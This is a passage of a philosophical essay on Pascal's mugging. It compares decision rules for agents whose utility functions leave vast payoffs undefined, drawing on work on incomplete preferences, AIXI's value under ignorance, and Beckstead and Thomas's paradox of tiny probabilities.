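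Assigning the same number to every payoff outside Pascal's domain treats vast goods and vast harms alike. Offered a choice between 10¹⁸ happy days and 10¹⁸ days of torture, both certain, Pascal would have no reason to prefer the happy days. Value also drops suddenly at the edge of his domain. If he values gains of up to 100,000 happy days at one Util per day, and any larger gain at 0, then adding one day to a gain of 100,000 days lowers its value from 100,000 Utils to 0.

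A default of 0 for outcomes outside Pascal's domain isn't neutral either. Adding 1,000 to every utility normally doesn't change what an agent should do. But suppose Pascal adds 1,000 to the utilities in his domain and leaves the default at 0. Outcomes outside the domain used to be exactly as good as losing the wallet, and now they are 1,000 Utils worse. He has to say which outcome they are as good as, and it's hard to see what could justify the answer.

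Two default values would be more sensible, perhaps 100,000 for vast goods and −100,000 for vast harms. Pascal would then prefer happiness to torture and still refuse the mugger. But every outcome would now have a value, and his utility function would have a ceiling and a floor.

### Requiring every completion to agree

Pascal could consider every way of filling in the missing values in his utility function, rather than picking one, and prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under all of them.

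The most developed approach to incomplete preferences represents them with a set of utility functions instead of a single one. Robert Aumann, who gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness in 1962, found the completeness axiom "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". In the usual version of the approach, given in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), an agent considers x at least as good as y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a number. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, discussed a rule of this kind for choosing between gambles, now known as prospectism.

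Paying the mugger is better on completions that set the payoff's value above about 10¹⁶, and refusing is better on the rest. So unless something limits the completions, Pascal has no preference between paying and refusing. The same is true when the mugger makes a threat, because the harm is bad enough to justify paying on some completions but not on others.

When the completions rank the options differently, the natural view is that either choice is permissible, and this may be right. According to Tarsney, we intuitively regard taking such long shots as optional rather than irrational. But this view won't satisfy someone who thinks Pascal makes a mistake when he hands over his wallet.

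Considering completions has one clear advantage over the strict rule because it allows gaps to cancel. Suppose the walker has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of meeting an Operator whether or not she takes her umbrella, and the meeting would lead to the same out-of-domain outcome either way. Each completion then adds the same amount to both options, so taking the umbrella is better on every completion. But the chances have to be exactly equal. If taking the umbrella lowered the chance of the meeting by only 10⁻³⁰, leaving it at home would be better on a completion that gives the outcome a value of 10³¹.

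In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) find the same weakness, but they think the rule works tolerably well when incomparability is mild. For example, a person may be unable to compare a career as an excellent clarinettist with one as an excellent philosopher, but still judge an outstanding clarinettist's career better than a mediocre philosopher's. The completions of such a view usually agree.

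Radical incomparability is harder to handle. In one example, a woman is 99.99% certain of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.01% to a view on which nobody can weigh one person's wellbeing against another's. She can save a hundred lives or prevent someone else's headache. Under utilitarianism, saving the lives is worth 1,000,000 and preventing the headache is worth 1. But under one completion of the rival view, preventing the headache is worth a trillion and saving the lives is worth 1. Even at 0.01%, that adds 100 million to the value of preventing the headache, so the rule gives her no preference for saving the hundred people.

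MacAskill and colleagues respond by putting the theories on a common scale, adjusting each theory's values for the available options so that their variance (how spread out they are) is the same for every theory. The completion least favourable to utilitarianism can then favour the headache only about as strongly as utilitarianism favours the lives, so the woman's 99.99% credence determines the choice.

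Pascal can't use this remedy directly, because the missing value is in a single utility function and there is no second theory to match it to. But the remedy works by limiting the completions, and if he accepted only those that value the payoff below 10¹⁶, they would all favour refusing. He would need a reason for that limit, and the limit would also have to hold for larger promises.

Pascal needs a single ceiling that covers every completion in the set, not just a separate ceiling for each. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) shows that, given certain continuity conditions on preferences, all the utility functions in the set can be bounded. But one function might level off at 10²⁰ Utils, another at 10³⁰ and so on without end, and if the promise is large enough, they may all still favour paying.

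### Does agreement demand too much?

Other critics think the completions agree too often. Hare's best-known puzzle, opaque sweetening, concerns a person who has no preference between two outcomes, even when one comes with a small bonus. In Francis and Gustafsson's example, she has no preference between becoming a lawyer and becoming a poet, even if one of the jobs paid a dollar more. A fair coin determines what each of two options gives her.

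| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

On every completion, the sweetened option is better by the value of a dollar, so she must prefer it. But she knows that whether the coin lands heads or tails, she would have no preference between what the two options give her if she saw the result. Some philosophers conclude that she needn't prefer the sweetened option.

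Francis and Gustafsson reply that we can't simply adopt the attitudes we know we will have later. Suppose one option gives someone the better prize if a coin lands heads, and the other gives her the same prize if it lands tails. She is certain that she will prefer one option once she sees the coin, but she should be indifferent now. They also argue that the person choosing in the career example should look at what she cares about in each career. Poetry is more fulfilling, and both options give her the same chance of that fulfillment. They also give her the same chance of a lawyer's salary, so the only difference left between them is the dollar.

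Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, develops the objection further. Someone who likes apples and oranges may have no preference between keeping what she has and trading two oranges for four apples, and likewise for trading two apples for four oranges. An even chance of the two trades gains her one apple and one orange on average. If she values both fruits in proportion to their number, every way of completing her preferences favours the gamble over keeping what she has. But the gamble always results in one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to what she has.

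Under Lederman's proposed principle of Negative Dominance, an agent who prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. He proves that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, this principle conflicts with Independence, the axiom that mixing each of two gambles with a third in the same proportion doesn't change which is preferred. Every theory that values gambles by their expected utilities across a set of utility functions satisfies Independence. Lederman also shows that a theory can consistently combine Negative Dominance with a weaker form of Independence.

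Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance with an example about pay and holidays. A job offers either $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, or a 50/50 gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so a person who values money and holidays in proportion to their amount should prefer the fixed package. She may prefer it to the gamble even if she has no preference between it and either of the gamble's possible outcomes.

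Their case seems persuasive where, as here, the incomparable outcomes are made of parts that the agent can value separately. It seems less persuasive for a gap like Pascal's, where the outcome is too large for him to value. The puzzles also remain. Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, refines Hare's rule using the rankings that the whole set of completions generates, and *Hard Choices Made Harder* derives an impossibility result from several independently plausible constraints on theories of this kind.

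Negative Dominance wouldn't settle Pascal's choice anyway. He prefers keeping his wallet to losing it, so the principle allows him to prefer refusing, but it doesn't require him to.

### Preparing for the worst completion

A more cautious agent would judge each option by the completion that values it least. This rule gives Pascal a preference where the completions disagree. The worst completion values 10¹⁸ happy days at barely more than 100,000 Utils, the value of the largest gain in his domain, so he refuses the mugger's offer. Promising a larger payoff doesn't help the mugger, since the worst completion needn't value it any more highly.

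The rule also lets Pascal accept a promise that he has good reason to believe. If he thought the mugger was as likely as not to deliver, paying would be worth at least 50,000 Utils. He should pay once the probability is above about one in 100,000. So for promises, using the worst completion is like capping payoffs at the edge of the domain.

Threats are different, because the worst completion of a vast harm lies as far down as the completions go. If they have no lower limit, any option with some chance of such a harm has no worst value, and the rule can't compare two options of that kind. Suppose, then, that no completion puts the harm below −L. Let p be the probability of the harm if Pascal refuses, and q its probability if he pays. On the worst completion,

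refusing = (1 − p) × 1 − p × L

paying = −q × L

Since p is tiny, paying comes out ahead when

(p − q) × L > 1

Pascal pays if the reduction in the chance of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, L, is greater than the value of the wallet. Suppose the wallet is worth 1 and paying lowers the chance of harm from 10⁻¹⁶ to zero, so that paying is worth 0. If L is 10¹⁵, refusing is worth 0.9 and Pascal keeps his wallet. If L is 10¹⁸, refusing is worth about −99 and he pays.

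So the rule protects Pascal against Bostrom's mugger, but it protects him against Yudkowsky's only if L is small. To be safe from both, he must set a floor on how bad an outcome might be, which is a substantial claim about the outcomes he said he couldn't value.

Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, propose a model of choice under uncertainty in which one act is more desirable than another only if it does better on both an optimistic and a pessimistic evaluation. If Pascal used his best and worst completions for the two evaluations, he would again have no preference between paying and refusing, because refusing does better on the worst completion but paying does better on a sufficiently generous one.

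The table compares the five rules. It assumes that the completions have no upper limit and sets the default number at 0.

| Rule | Promise | Threat | 90% gap or a certain 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gap leaves an option without a value | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Ignore the gap and rescale | Refuse | Refuse | 90% gap |
| Fill the gap with 0 | Refuse | Refuse | Certain 9 |
| Require every completion to agree | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
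| Use the worst completion, with harms limited to L | Refuse | Pay if L is above about 10¹⁶ | Certain 9 |

Replacing an undefined value with 0 does best on the three test cases, but it is also the only rule in the table that makes an agent indifferent between certain bliss and certain torture. The three cases are therefore too limited to settle which rule is best.

### Histories that break off

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) treat a related gap mathematically. They study AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent that exchanges actions and observations with an unknown environment. AIXI starts from a complexity prior over possible environments and chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward. Wyeth and Hutter let it pursue goals other than total reward by assigning a utility to each endless history of actions and observations.

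AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict observations one after another. Some may stop making predictions at some point, so they describe only the beginning of a history. AIXI can't exclude these programs, because no algorithm can identify them all. As a result, the probabilities it assigns to the possible next observations may add up to less than 1.

Suppose a hypothesis assigns a probability of 0.5 to the next observation being 0 and 0.3 to it being 1, and leaves the remaining 0.2 unassigned. A history has a utility of 10 if the next observation is 0 and 4 if it is 1. The known part contributes 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2 to the expected utility. The contribution of the missing 0.2 depends on how we interpret it.

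Many researchers have treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. The agent then needs a utility for a history that has ended. If that utility is 0, the total stays at 6.2. But when every reward is negative, a utility of 0 makes dying look better than carrying on. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on the suicidal behaviour of such agents.

They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. The hypothesis doesn't specify how the history continues, so the agent considers every way of distributing the 0.2 among the possible continuations. The resulting set of probability distributions is called a credal set. In the example, expected utility ranges from 7, if all the 0.2 goes to histories with a utility of 4, to 8.2, if it all goes to histories with a utility of 10.

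To get a single number, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, an extension of the ordinary expectation to probabilities that don't add up. For a utility function that is never negative, it adds up, over every level b from zero upwards, the probability that utility is at least b:

expected utility = ∫₀^∞ P(utility ≥ b) db

In the example, the agent is certain of a utility of at least 4, since every continuation gives that much. The hypothesis guarantees only a 0.5 probability of reaching any higher level up to 10. The Choquet integral is therefore 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 7, the lowest value in the range. Wyeth and Hutter note that the integral gives the lowest value whenever utilities are bounded, so an agent that uses it prepares for the worst. They also prove that the integral equals an ordinary expectation in which each broken-off history has the utility of its worst possible continuation.

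The Choquet integral gives the same values as AIXI's standard formula if rewards come from a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0, and later rewards are discounted enough to keep their total finite. In that case, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, which adds zero to the total, as death does.

When an environment has no reward of 0, the two methods can recommend different policies. In one of their examples, the agent chooses 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward, but each choice of 2 brings a 50% chance that the history breaks off before the reward arrives. The first step has a weight of 1/2, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. On the standard formula, always choosing 1 is worth 1 and always choosing 2 is worth 2/3. The other method fills in the worst possible continuation of a broken-off history, which here is an endless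 run of 1s because 1 is the smallest reward. This raises the value of always choosing 2 to 4/3, so the agent should choose 2.

Wyeth and Hutter also prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history fixes its utility as closely as we like. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. For example, if an agent can press a button only once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it presses, waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing. Their other main result is that if the utility function is continuous and a program can approach both the utilities and the probabilities from below, then a program can also approach the Choquet value and the best achievable value from below. This is not true in general of the standard value when rewards can be negative.

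None of this supplies the value Pascal is missing, because AIXI has a different problem. AIXI doesn't know which complete history it will get, but every complete history has a utility, so it can look for the worst continuation. The mugger tells Pascal exactly what will happen, 10¹⁸ happy days in a row, but Pascal has no utility for that outcome. He would have to make up possible values for it before he could take the worst one.

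The size of the payoff also stops mattering. AIXI has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, and a continuous utility function on the resulting histories is always bounded, so the utility of a worst continuation never falls below some fixed floor. Pascal has no such floor unless he chooses L himself.

Wyeth and Hutter write that their interpretation doesn't justify pessimism as a response to ignorance. They mention Solomonoff's method as an alternative, which roughly ignores any hypothesis that has stopped predicting and rescales the others. In the example with 0.5 and 0.3, rescaling gives 6.2/0.8 = 7.75. They would like a philosophically justified way of rescaling, but leave finding one to future work.

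## What a mugger can still offer

Suppose Pascal ignores outcomes outside his utility function's domain and rescales the other probabilities, although nobody has justified this rule. *Comments on Pascal's Mugging*, a post on LessWrong, asks whether an artificial intelligence whose utility function was well defined only within a certain range would produce an error message or crash when mugged. Pascal's rule lets him still choose an action when he is mugged.

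Suppose Pascal assigns values only to gains and losses of up to 10¹² happy days, about 2.7 billion years. Each day is worth 1 Util, keeping his wallet is also worth 1, and losing it for nothing is worth 0. If a mugger promises him 10¹⁸ days, Pascal ignores the promise because it falls outside that range, and he keeps his wallet.

### The largest promise with a value

The mugger can come back with a smaller promise. If he offers exactly 10¹² days and Pascal's credence in him is p, paying is worth

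p × 10¹² + (1 − p) × 0

Pascal hands over the wallet whenever p is above 10⁻¹², which is roughly the chance of correctly calling forty coin flips in a row. A threat of 10¹² days of misery works the same way if paying lowers the probability of that misery by more than 10⁻¹².

The limit does help, because the mugger can no longer make up for an implausible story by naming a bigger number. At the credence of 10⁻¹⁶ in Bostrom's dialogue, the new offer is worth a ten-thousandth of a Util, so Pascal refuses. To persuade him, the mugger has to become 10,000 times more believable.

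A ceiling on utility would have the same effect. Suppose u(n) = n for gains of up to 10¹² days, and u(n) = 10¹² for every larger gain. Whatever number the mugger names, p × u(n) is at most p × 10¹², so his promise can succeed only if p is above 10⁻¹². The two functions still give different values for larger promises, as the table shows for a credence of one in a million.

| Promise | Domain ends at 10¹² days | Utility levels off at 10¹² |
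|---|---|---|
| 10¹² days | Worth a million Utils: pay | Worth a million Utils: pay |
| 10¹² + 1 days | Ignored: refuse | Worth a million Utils: pay |
| 10¹⁸ days | Ignored: refuse | Worth a million Utils: pay |

If Pascal's utility function assigns no value to payoffs above some limit, he turns down a promise that exceeds the limit by even one day of life. This protects him only from muggers who don't know the limit, because one who does can promise a payoff just within it.

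Leaving enormous payoffs undefined also exposes Pascal to a swindle that wouldn't work on someone whose utilities have a ceiling and a floor. Suppose the mugger has proved his powers and offers to toss a coin in return for the wallet. On heads, Pascal gets 2 happy days. On tails, he gets 10¹⁸ days of misery. Pascal ignores tails, rescales the probability of heads to 1, and pays, because 2 happy days are worth more to him than the wallet. With a floor of −10¹², he would have valued the gamble at about minus half a trillion Utils.

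A defender of the partial function can fairly say that a ceiling has its own implausible implication, that someone with 10¹² happy days gains nothing from another one. The partial function doesn't imply this. The best reply to the smaller promise is to lower the limit until accepting such offers looks sensible. If the domain ended at 100,000 days, Pascal would accept only if the chance of another 274 years were better than one in 100,000. People give up a day's pleasure for medical tests at comparable odds, and nobody thinks they are being exploited.

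*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposes limiting the product of probability and utility instead. Its Anti-Mugging Axiom requires that product to be bounded over all events for any given state of knowledge. Pascal's partial function satisfies this for every event with a value, since the product can't exceed 10¹². But the axiom doesn't specify a bound, and a suitable one is hard to find because a bound on the product can't distinguish a tiny chance of an enormous good from a large chance of a modest one. If the bound is twenty happy years, a mugger can still take almost that much from Pascal. If it is much lower, Pascal can't give full weight to a nearly certain twenty years of happy retirement, and may save too little.

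### One more day

Any limit on the domain faces a simple argument:

1. One extra happy day has a value.
2. If n extra happy days have a value, so do n + 1.
3. Therefore, every finite number of extra happy days has a value.

The conclusion follows by mathematical induction. To resist it, Pascal has to say that step 2 fails somewhere. With his present domain it fails at 10¹² happy days, so he can value about 2.7 billion happy years but not one day more.

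The conclusion isn't quite enough for the mugger, because a utility function with a ceiling also gives every finite number of days a value. He needs the value to keep growing. So let him ask Pascal to compare n days for certain with an even chance of n − 1 or n + 1 days. For 100 days Pascal is indifferent, since each day is worth the same to him. If he is also indifferent for 10¹² days, then

10¹² = ½ × (10¹² − 1) + ½ × u(10¹² + 1)

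and u(10¹² + 1) must be 10¹² + 1. The next question fixes the value of 10¹² + 2 days, and so on. To keep his limit, Pascal must have no answer to the question about 10¹² days, although he could answer the same question about 10¹² − 1.

The argument resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if it never does, a single grain is a heap. Philosophers often blame the vagueness of the word "heap", and a defender can claim that "has a value for Pascal" is vague too. The defender can then choose among several theories of vagueness. Perhaps there is a last number of days with a value, but nobody can know what it is. Perhaps there are many acceptable places to draw the line, and step 2 fails at some number wherever we draw it, but no single number is the last one with a value in every case. Or truth may come in degrees, so that each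 use of step 2 leads to a slightly less true conclusion.

All three theories offer a way to reject the argument without naming the last number that has a value, but the mugger can still make a smaller promise. Suppose the acceptable lines run from 10¹¹ to 10¹³ days. A promise of 10¹¹ days has a value wherever Pascal draws the line, and he pays if his credence is above 10⁻¹¹. If it is below 10⁻¹³, he refuses on every line. Between those figures, whether he pays for some promises depends on which line he draws, so vagueness blurs the threshold but doesn't remove it.

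A vague line is also harder to accept when so much depends on it. It usually matters little whether a pile is still a heap after losing one grain. But if Pascal thinks the mugger is as likely as not to deliver, adding one day too many to the offer changes its value from half a trillion Utils to nothing.

Pascal could avoid the sudden drop by weighting each payoff by the degree to which it has a value. Suppose that degree is 1 up to 10¹² days and 10¹²/n for any larger number of days n. Then n days count for n × 10¹²/n = 10¹² Utils, and no promise can count for more. If the degree falls faster than 1/n, larger gains count for less than smaller ones. If it falls in proportion to 1/√n, the weighted value grows without limit, and a large enough promise will get him to hand over his wallet at any positive credence.

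The other reply is that Pascal's understanding is limited, so his values cover only the familiar cases in which he formed them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses someone who draws the curve of his values to fit his decisions, and considers the complaint that such a curve is over-fitted, like a statistical model that follows every quirk in the data. Carlsmith replies that simple models are usually a better guide to the truth about the world, but that he is assuming there is no truth for this curve to match. He even asks why we should draw curves at all. If he is right, step 2 may only summarise Pascal's judgements so far, without binding him in cases he hasn't judged.

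But then the mugger can ask him to judge some more. Going through a trillion single days at one per second would take about 32,000 years, so the mugger might suggest doubling instead, on the principle that if n days have a value, so do n days followed by n more. Starting from one day, forty doublings go past 10¹² and sixty go past 10¹⁸. Pascal could consider all sixty in an evening, but he couldn't do the same for 3^^^^3 days, because even the number of doublings would be far too long to write out. His limited understanding therefore gives him a better defence against Yudkowsky's mugger than against Bostrom's.

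Pascal may find that he stops having an opinion somewhere around the fortieth doubling. If so, the mugger can't argue him into a preference by pointing out that having one would be tidier. But Pascal may form an opinion after thinking about it for longer, so his lack of one shouldn't be treated as permanent.

### Learning to value larger payoffs

Suppose Pascal has started on the doublings. He expects that by tomorrow he will value each day at one Util, for gains of up to 10¹⁸ days. His credence that the mugger will deliver 10¹⁸ days stays at 10⁻¹⁶.

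If the offer expires tonight, he refuses it, because today he ignores the payoff and compares a gain of 0 Utils with a loss of 1. But he knows that tomorrow he will value the offer at 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 Utils and will think he gave up a net gain of 99.

If the mugger's offer stays open until tomorrow, the victim has a reason to interfere with his own later choice. A friend offers to lock up his wallet until the mugger has left town. The friend charges 0.1 Utils for this and another 0.1 to unlock it early.

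| Plan | Value today | Value tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Lock up the wallet and leave it there | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Keep the wallet free and pay the mugger tomorrow | 0 | 100 |
| Lock it up, unlock it early and pay the mugger | −0.2 | 99.8 |

Today Pascal likes the first plan best, so he pays the fee. Tomorrow he pays to unlock the wallet and gives it to the mugger. He has then carried out the third plan, which he ranks below the second on both days. If he foresees this, he can save both fees by not locking up the wallet, but he will still expect to do something tomorrow that he rejects today.

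How he should respond depends on why his values will change. If he will understand long lives better tomorrow, he has a reason to defer to his future judgement now, as he would to a better-informed friend. But then the payoff already counts in today's decision, and even a small chance that he will come to value it may be enough to make him pay, as it was when he was unsure which utility function he had.

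The defender's best reply is that Pascal's tastes will change without his learning anything, as they might if someone drugged his wine, and he needn't obey tastes he doesn't yet have. This reply is consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that he can't value enormous payoffs because he doesn't understand them, since coming to value them would then seem to involve learning.

A defender might also accept that Pascal will learn, but limit what the new outcomes can be worth. Thomas Colthurst (2013) discusses a related problem from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. A robot has a utility function over one set of states, then discovers that a different set describes the universe better, so it needs a utility function for the new states. De Blanc's solution maps between the two sets using information about how the robot's actions affect the probabilities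 of states in each.

If such a mapping matches every new outcome to a mixture of old ones, the new outcome's value is an average of old values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Tomorrow, Pascal would then value 10¹⁸ days at no more than 10¹² Utils. The offer would be worth at most 10⁻⁴ Utils, and he would refuse it on both days. This removes the conflict, but only because his values now have an upper limit.

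### Balfour's mugger

So far the mugger has relied on magic. In Balfour's dialogue, a descendant of Pascal is drinking in a pub when a stranger asks him for a pint. This Pascal values everyone's happiness equally, without limit. The stranger gives him some papers on the future of humanity, which Pascal checks online. The papers suggest that the Earth will remain habitable for about a billion years. If an average of a billion people are alive at a time, about ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) people could still come to exist.

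The mugger says that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will wipe out humanity. Pascal gives this a credence of one in a billion. The brewery that makes his beer also develops vaccines, the mugger continues, and it needs another £2 to keep the electricity on at the vaccine plant. No other pub sells the beer, so Pascal's purchase could save everyone. Given the plague, Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a million. Together the claims have a credence of 10⁻¹⁵, and buying the pint saves an expected

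10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives

Pascal objects that humanity might die out later anyway, which he thinks is 99% likely. This cuts the figure to a tenth of a life. The mugger puts an average life at 20,000 days, so the pint is still worth 2,000 days of life (he says 200 in the dialogue, apparently by mistake), and Pascal buys the pint.

Bostrom's mugger picks the size of his reward, which gives Pascal a reason to be suspicious. Balfour's mugger takes his figure from published research, so Pascal can doubt that the plague and the electricity bill are real, but he has less reason to doubt how much is at stake if they are.

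The mugger then tells Pascal that tiny chances of affecting humanity's future will dictate his choices for the rest of his life. If he is choosing between two shops, the route to one might pass an important diplomatic building, where he could crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the other shop's bright orange packaging might make a future leader more impulsive, whereas the shop near the diplomats uses a calming blue. He concludes that the risks balance out, much as Yudkowsky's commenter did about typing QWERTYUIOP. The mugger replies that two far-fetched stories needn't be equally probable. With 10¹⁶ lives of 20,000 days at stake, a difference of 10⁻²⁰ in the probability of extinction is worth 2 happy days, which is probably more than any difference between the groceries.

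A partial utility function handles these cases well. The long future contains 2 × 10²⁰ happy days, far outside the function's domain, which ends at 10¹², so Pascal ignores it, keeps his £2 and shops wherever he likes. The mugger can scale down the plague to fit the domain, but at a credence of 10⁻¹⁵, saving 10¹² days is worth only a thousandth of a Util. However, some large risks are real, which makes the proposal harder to defend.

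### Funnels and ordinary disasters

*Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more general version of the problem. Suppose everything that might result from an action is plotted on a chart, with less probable results further to the right and better ones higher up. The results on the left are fairly close together. Further right, they spread up and down faster than their probabilities shrink, so the chart is shaped like a funnel. The series attributes this shape to unbounded utility combined with a positive probability for every possibility, which is much the same combination that made de Blanc's sums diverge.

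The series argues that a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation is more likely than a payment to the mugger to save the astronomical number of lives he promises. But this doesn't remove the funnel, because the donation also has a remote chance of enormous results.

Pascal's utility function assigns no value to enormous gains or losses, so his expected utility sums converge, as they would with a bounded utility function. Considering less and less probable outcomes therefore won't keep reversing his decisions.

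The cut also removes results that aren't improbable. Suppose a health ministry uses Pascal's domain and rule, and counts each death as a loss of 10,000 happy days. Its domain then ends at 100 million deaths. If a virus has a 1% chance of killing 90 million people, the expected loss is 9 billion days, and the ministry will spend heavily to prevent it. If the virus would kill 200 million, the loss has no defined value and the ministry ignores it, even if the chance is 50%. The ministry would also ignore a programme that added one happy year to the life of each of the world's 8 billion people, because the gain of almost 3 × 10¹² days is outside its domain.

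Other ways of cutting off the funnel are less severe. One agent in the series ignores every possibility with a probability below one in a trillion. If its chance of preventing extinction is lower than that, it might as well spend its money on luxuries as donate. Another agent has a bounded utility function, so that creating 10⁴⁰ happy lives is only 10¹⁰ times as good as saving one. A one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction is then worth a hundredth of a life, and donating to a malaria charity is better. But both agents would take a 10% chance of preventing extinction very seriously, while an agent who ignores out-of-domain outcomes would not.

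A defender of the proposal can raise the limit to cover the deaths of everyone alive, a loss of 8 × 10¹³ days at 10,000 days each. Balfour's mugger would still fail if he appealed only to people alive today, because 10⁻¹⁵ × 8 × 10¹³ is 0.08, but he would succeed if Pascal found him a hundred times more believable. The higher limit still seems a reasonable compromise, since the disasters that governments plan for are far more probable than one in 10 trillion. But it covers extinction only if Pascal leaves future generations out of his utility function. If he includes them, a disaster that kills half of humanity has a defined value, but one that kills everybody may not, because it also ends the long future.

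The limit's effect also depends on how we divide up a disaster. A *Summary* of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes a similar problem for people who ignore improbable risks. The probability of extinction from an asteroid on 4 January 2055 is below any plausible threshold, while the probability of extinction from a pandemic this century may be well above it, and we have no rule for how specifically to describe a risk. With a limit on size, ten national ministries that each expected 20 million deaths from the virus would all act, but a single ministry responsible for the same ten countries would ignore the total of 200 million.

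The defender's best reply is to give such disasters some weight. Pascal may not know how bad 200 million deaths are, but he can be sure they are at least as bad as 100 million. If the ministry counts every larger disaster as a loss of 10¹² days, a 1% chance of the virus is an expected loss of at least 10 billion days, which gives the ministry an excellent reason to act. A mugger who threatens extinction then has a reason to approach the ministry, because it will pay the price of a wallet whenever paying lowers the risk by more than 10⁻¹².

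## How the other answers to the mugging compare

Pascal still faces some choice that looks wrong if he raises the limit above which payoffs have no defined value, blurs it, or counts every larger payoff as if it lay at the limit. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any theory for ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive features, whether or not it leaves some values undefined.

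### The devil's tickets

In their example, a dying person holds a ticket good for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1 per cent.

| Deal | Happy years | Probability | Expected years |
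|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 0.5 | about 5 × 10⁶⁹² |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻²¹ | about 2 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ |

Each exchange looks excellent, but someone who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Under a reckless theory, they should make them all anyway. For any certain good and any positive probability, some finite payoff is large enough to make the gamble better. Philosophers also call this view fanaticism. Under a timid theory, there is a point in the series where no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability, so the exchanges should stop there. The remaining option is to reject transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas do not pursue that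 option.

Bostrom's mugger in effect skips to about deal 36,800, where the probability is 10⁻¹⁶. Anyone who would take the first few deals but refuse the mugger needs to explain what changes in between. Pascal can explain it with his partial utility function. If its domain ends at 10¹² days and he ignores larger gains, he is timid. He takes the first nine deals and refuses the tenth, because 10 billion years fall outside the domain.

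Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to make refusing one exchange in a long series look like a larger fault than it may sound. A golden ticket has a 10% chance of being drawn, and if it is, a machine saves 1,000 lives. An engineer proposes a new machine that saves 10,000 lives but has a 1% chance of failing, in which case it saves 999. This seems a clear improvement, as does the next model, which saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives when it works and nobody when it fails. A theory that is timid at this point ranks this machine, which has a 9.9% overall chance of working, no higher than the original, which has a 10% chance. It must therefore reject one of the engineer's changes, although each change saves at most one fewer life in an unlikely failure and ten times as many lives in a case 99 times as probable.

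### A ceiling on utility

A bounded utility function is the most familiar way to be timid. If happy years beyond the first million add no value, the dying person takes six deals and refuses the seventh. Pascal refuses Bostrom's mugger only if the bound is below about 10¹⁶ Utils.

Another argument for a ceiling on utility does not depend on the mugging. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, lists the standard axioms from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility, and notes that they imply a bounded utility function. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that Savage's axioms do too. Unbounded utility conflicts most clearly with the Continuity axiom, which requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is worse than Y. Let Z be no extra days, Y one happy day, and X a St Petersburg gamble paid in happy days. Suppose a mixture gives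 X with positive probability q and Z otherwise. If the game stops after 2/q flips, its expected value is 2/q days, so a chance q of playing it is worth 2 days. The full gamble is at least as good, so the mixture is better than Y however small q is, which violates Continuity.

An agent who satisfies the axioms therefore can't recognise a St Petersburg gamble, and anyone with unbounded utility can construct one by choosing outcomes worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. Savage's theory requires the agent to rank this gamble, because it covers every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world. The argument depends on that requirement. An agent who ranks fewer gambles, as Wakker's theory permits, can satisfy weaker axioms and keep unbounded utility.

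Yudkowsky, the writer who loves life without limit, rejects the ceiling because it misdescribes what he wants. In *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009), he considers a series of trades much like the devil's and finds no finite lifespan long enough to make him indifferent to living longer. He thinks a theory of choice should tell him how to pursue his values, not replace them. This is a serious objection to anyone who adopts a ceiling merely to escape the mugger. It is weaker against the argument from the axioms or Christiano's proofs, which are meant to show that limitless preferences conflict with one another. Someone whose preferences are inconsistent has to revise at least one of them, even if he holds them all sincerely.

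The ceiling also affects choices that don't involve tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is very close to the ceiling, and compare two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra happy years add almost no value under the ceiling, so the extra second of misery can outweigh them and make the first gamble better.

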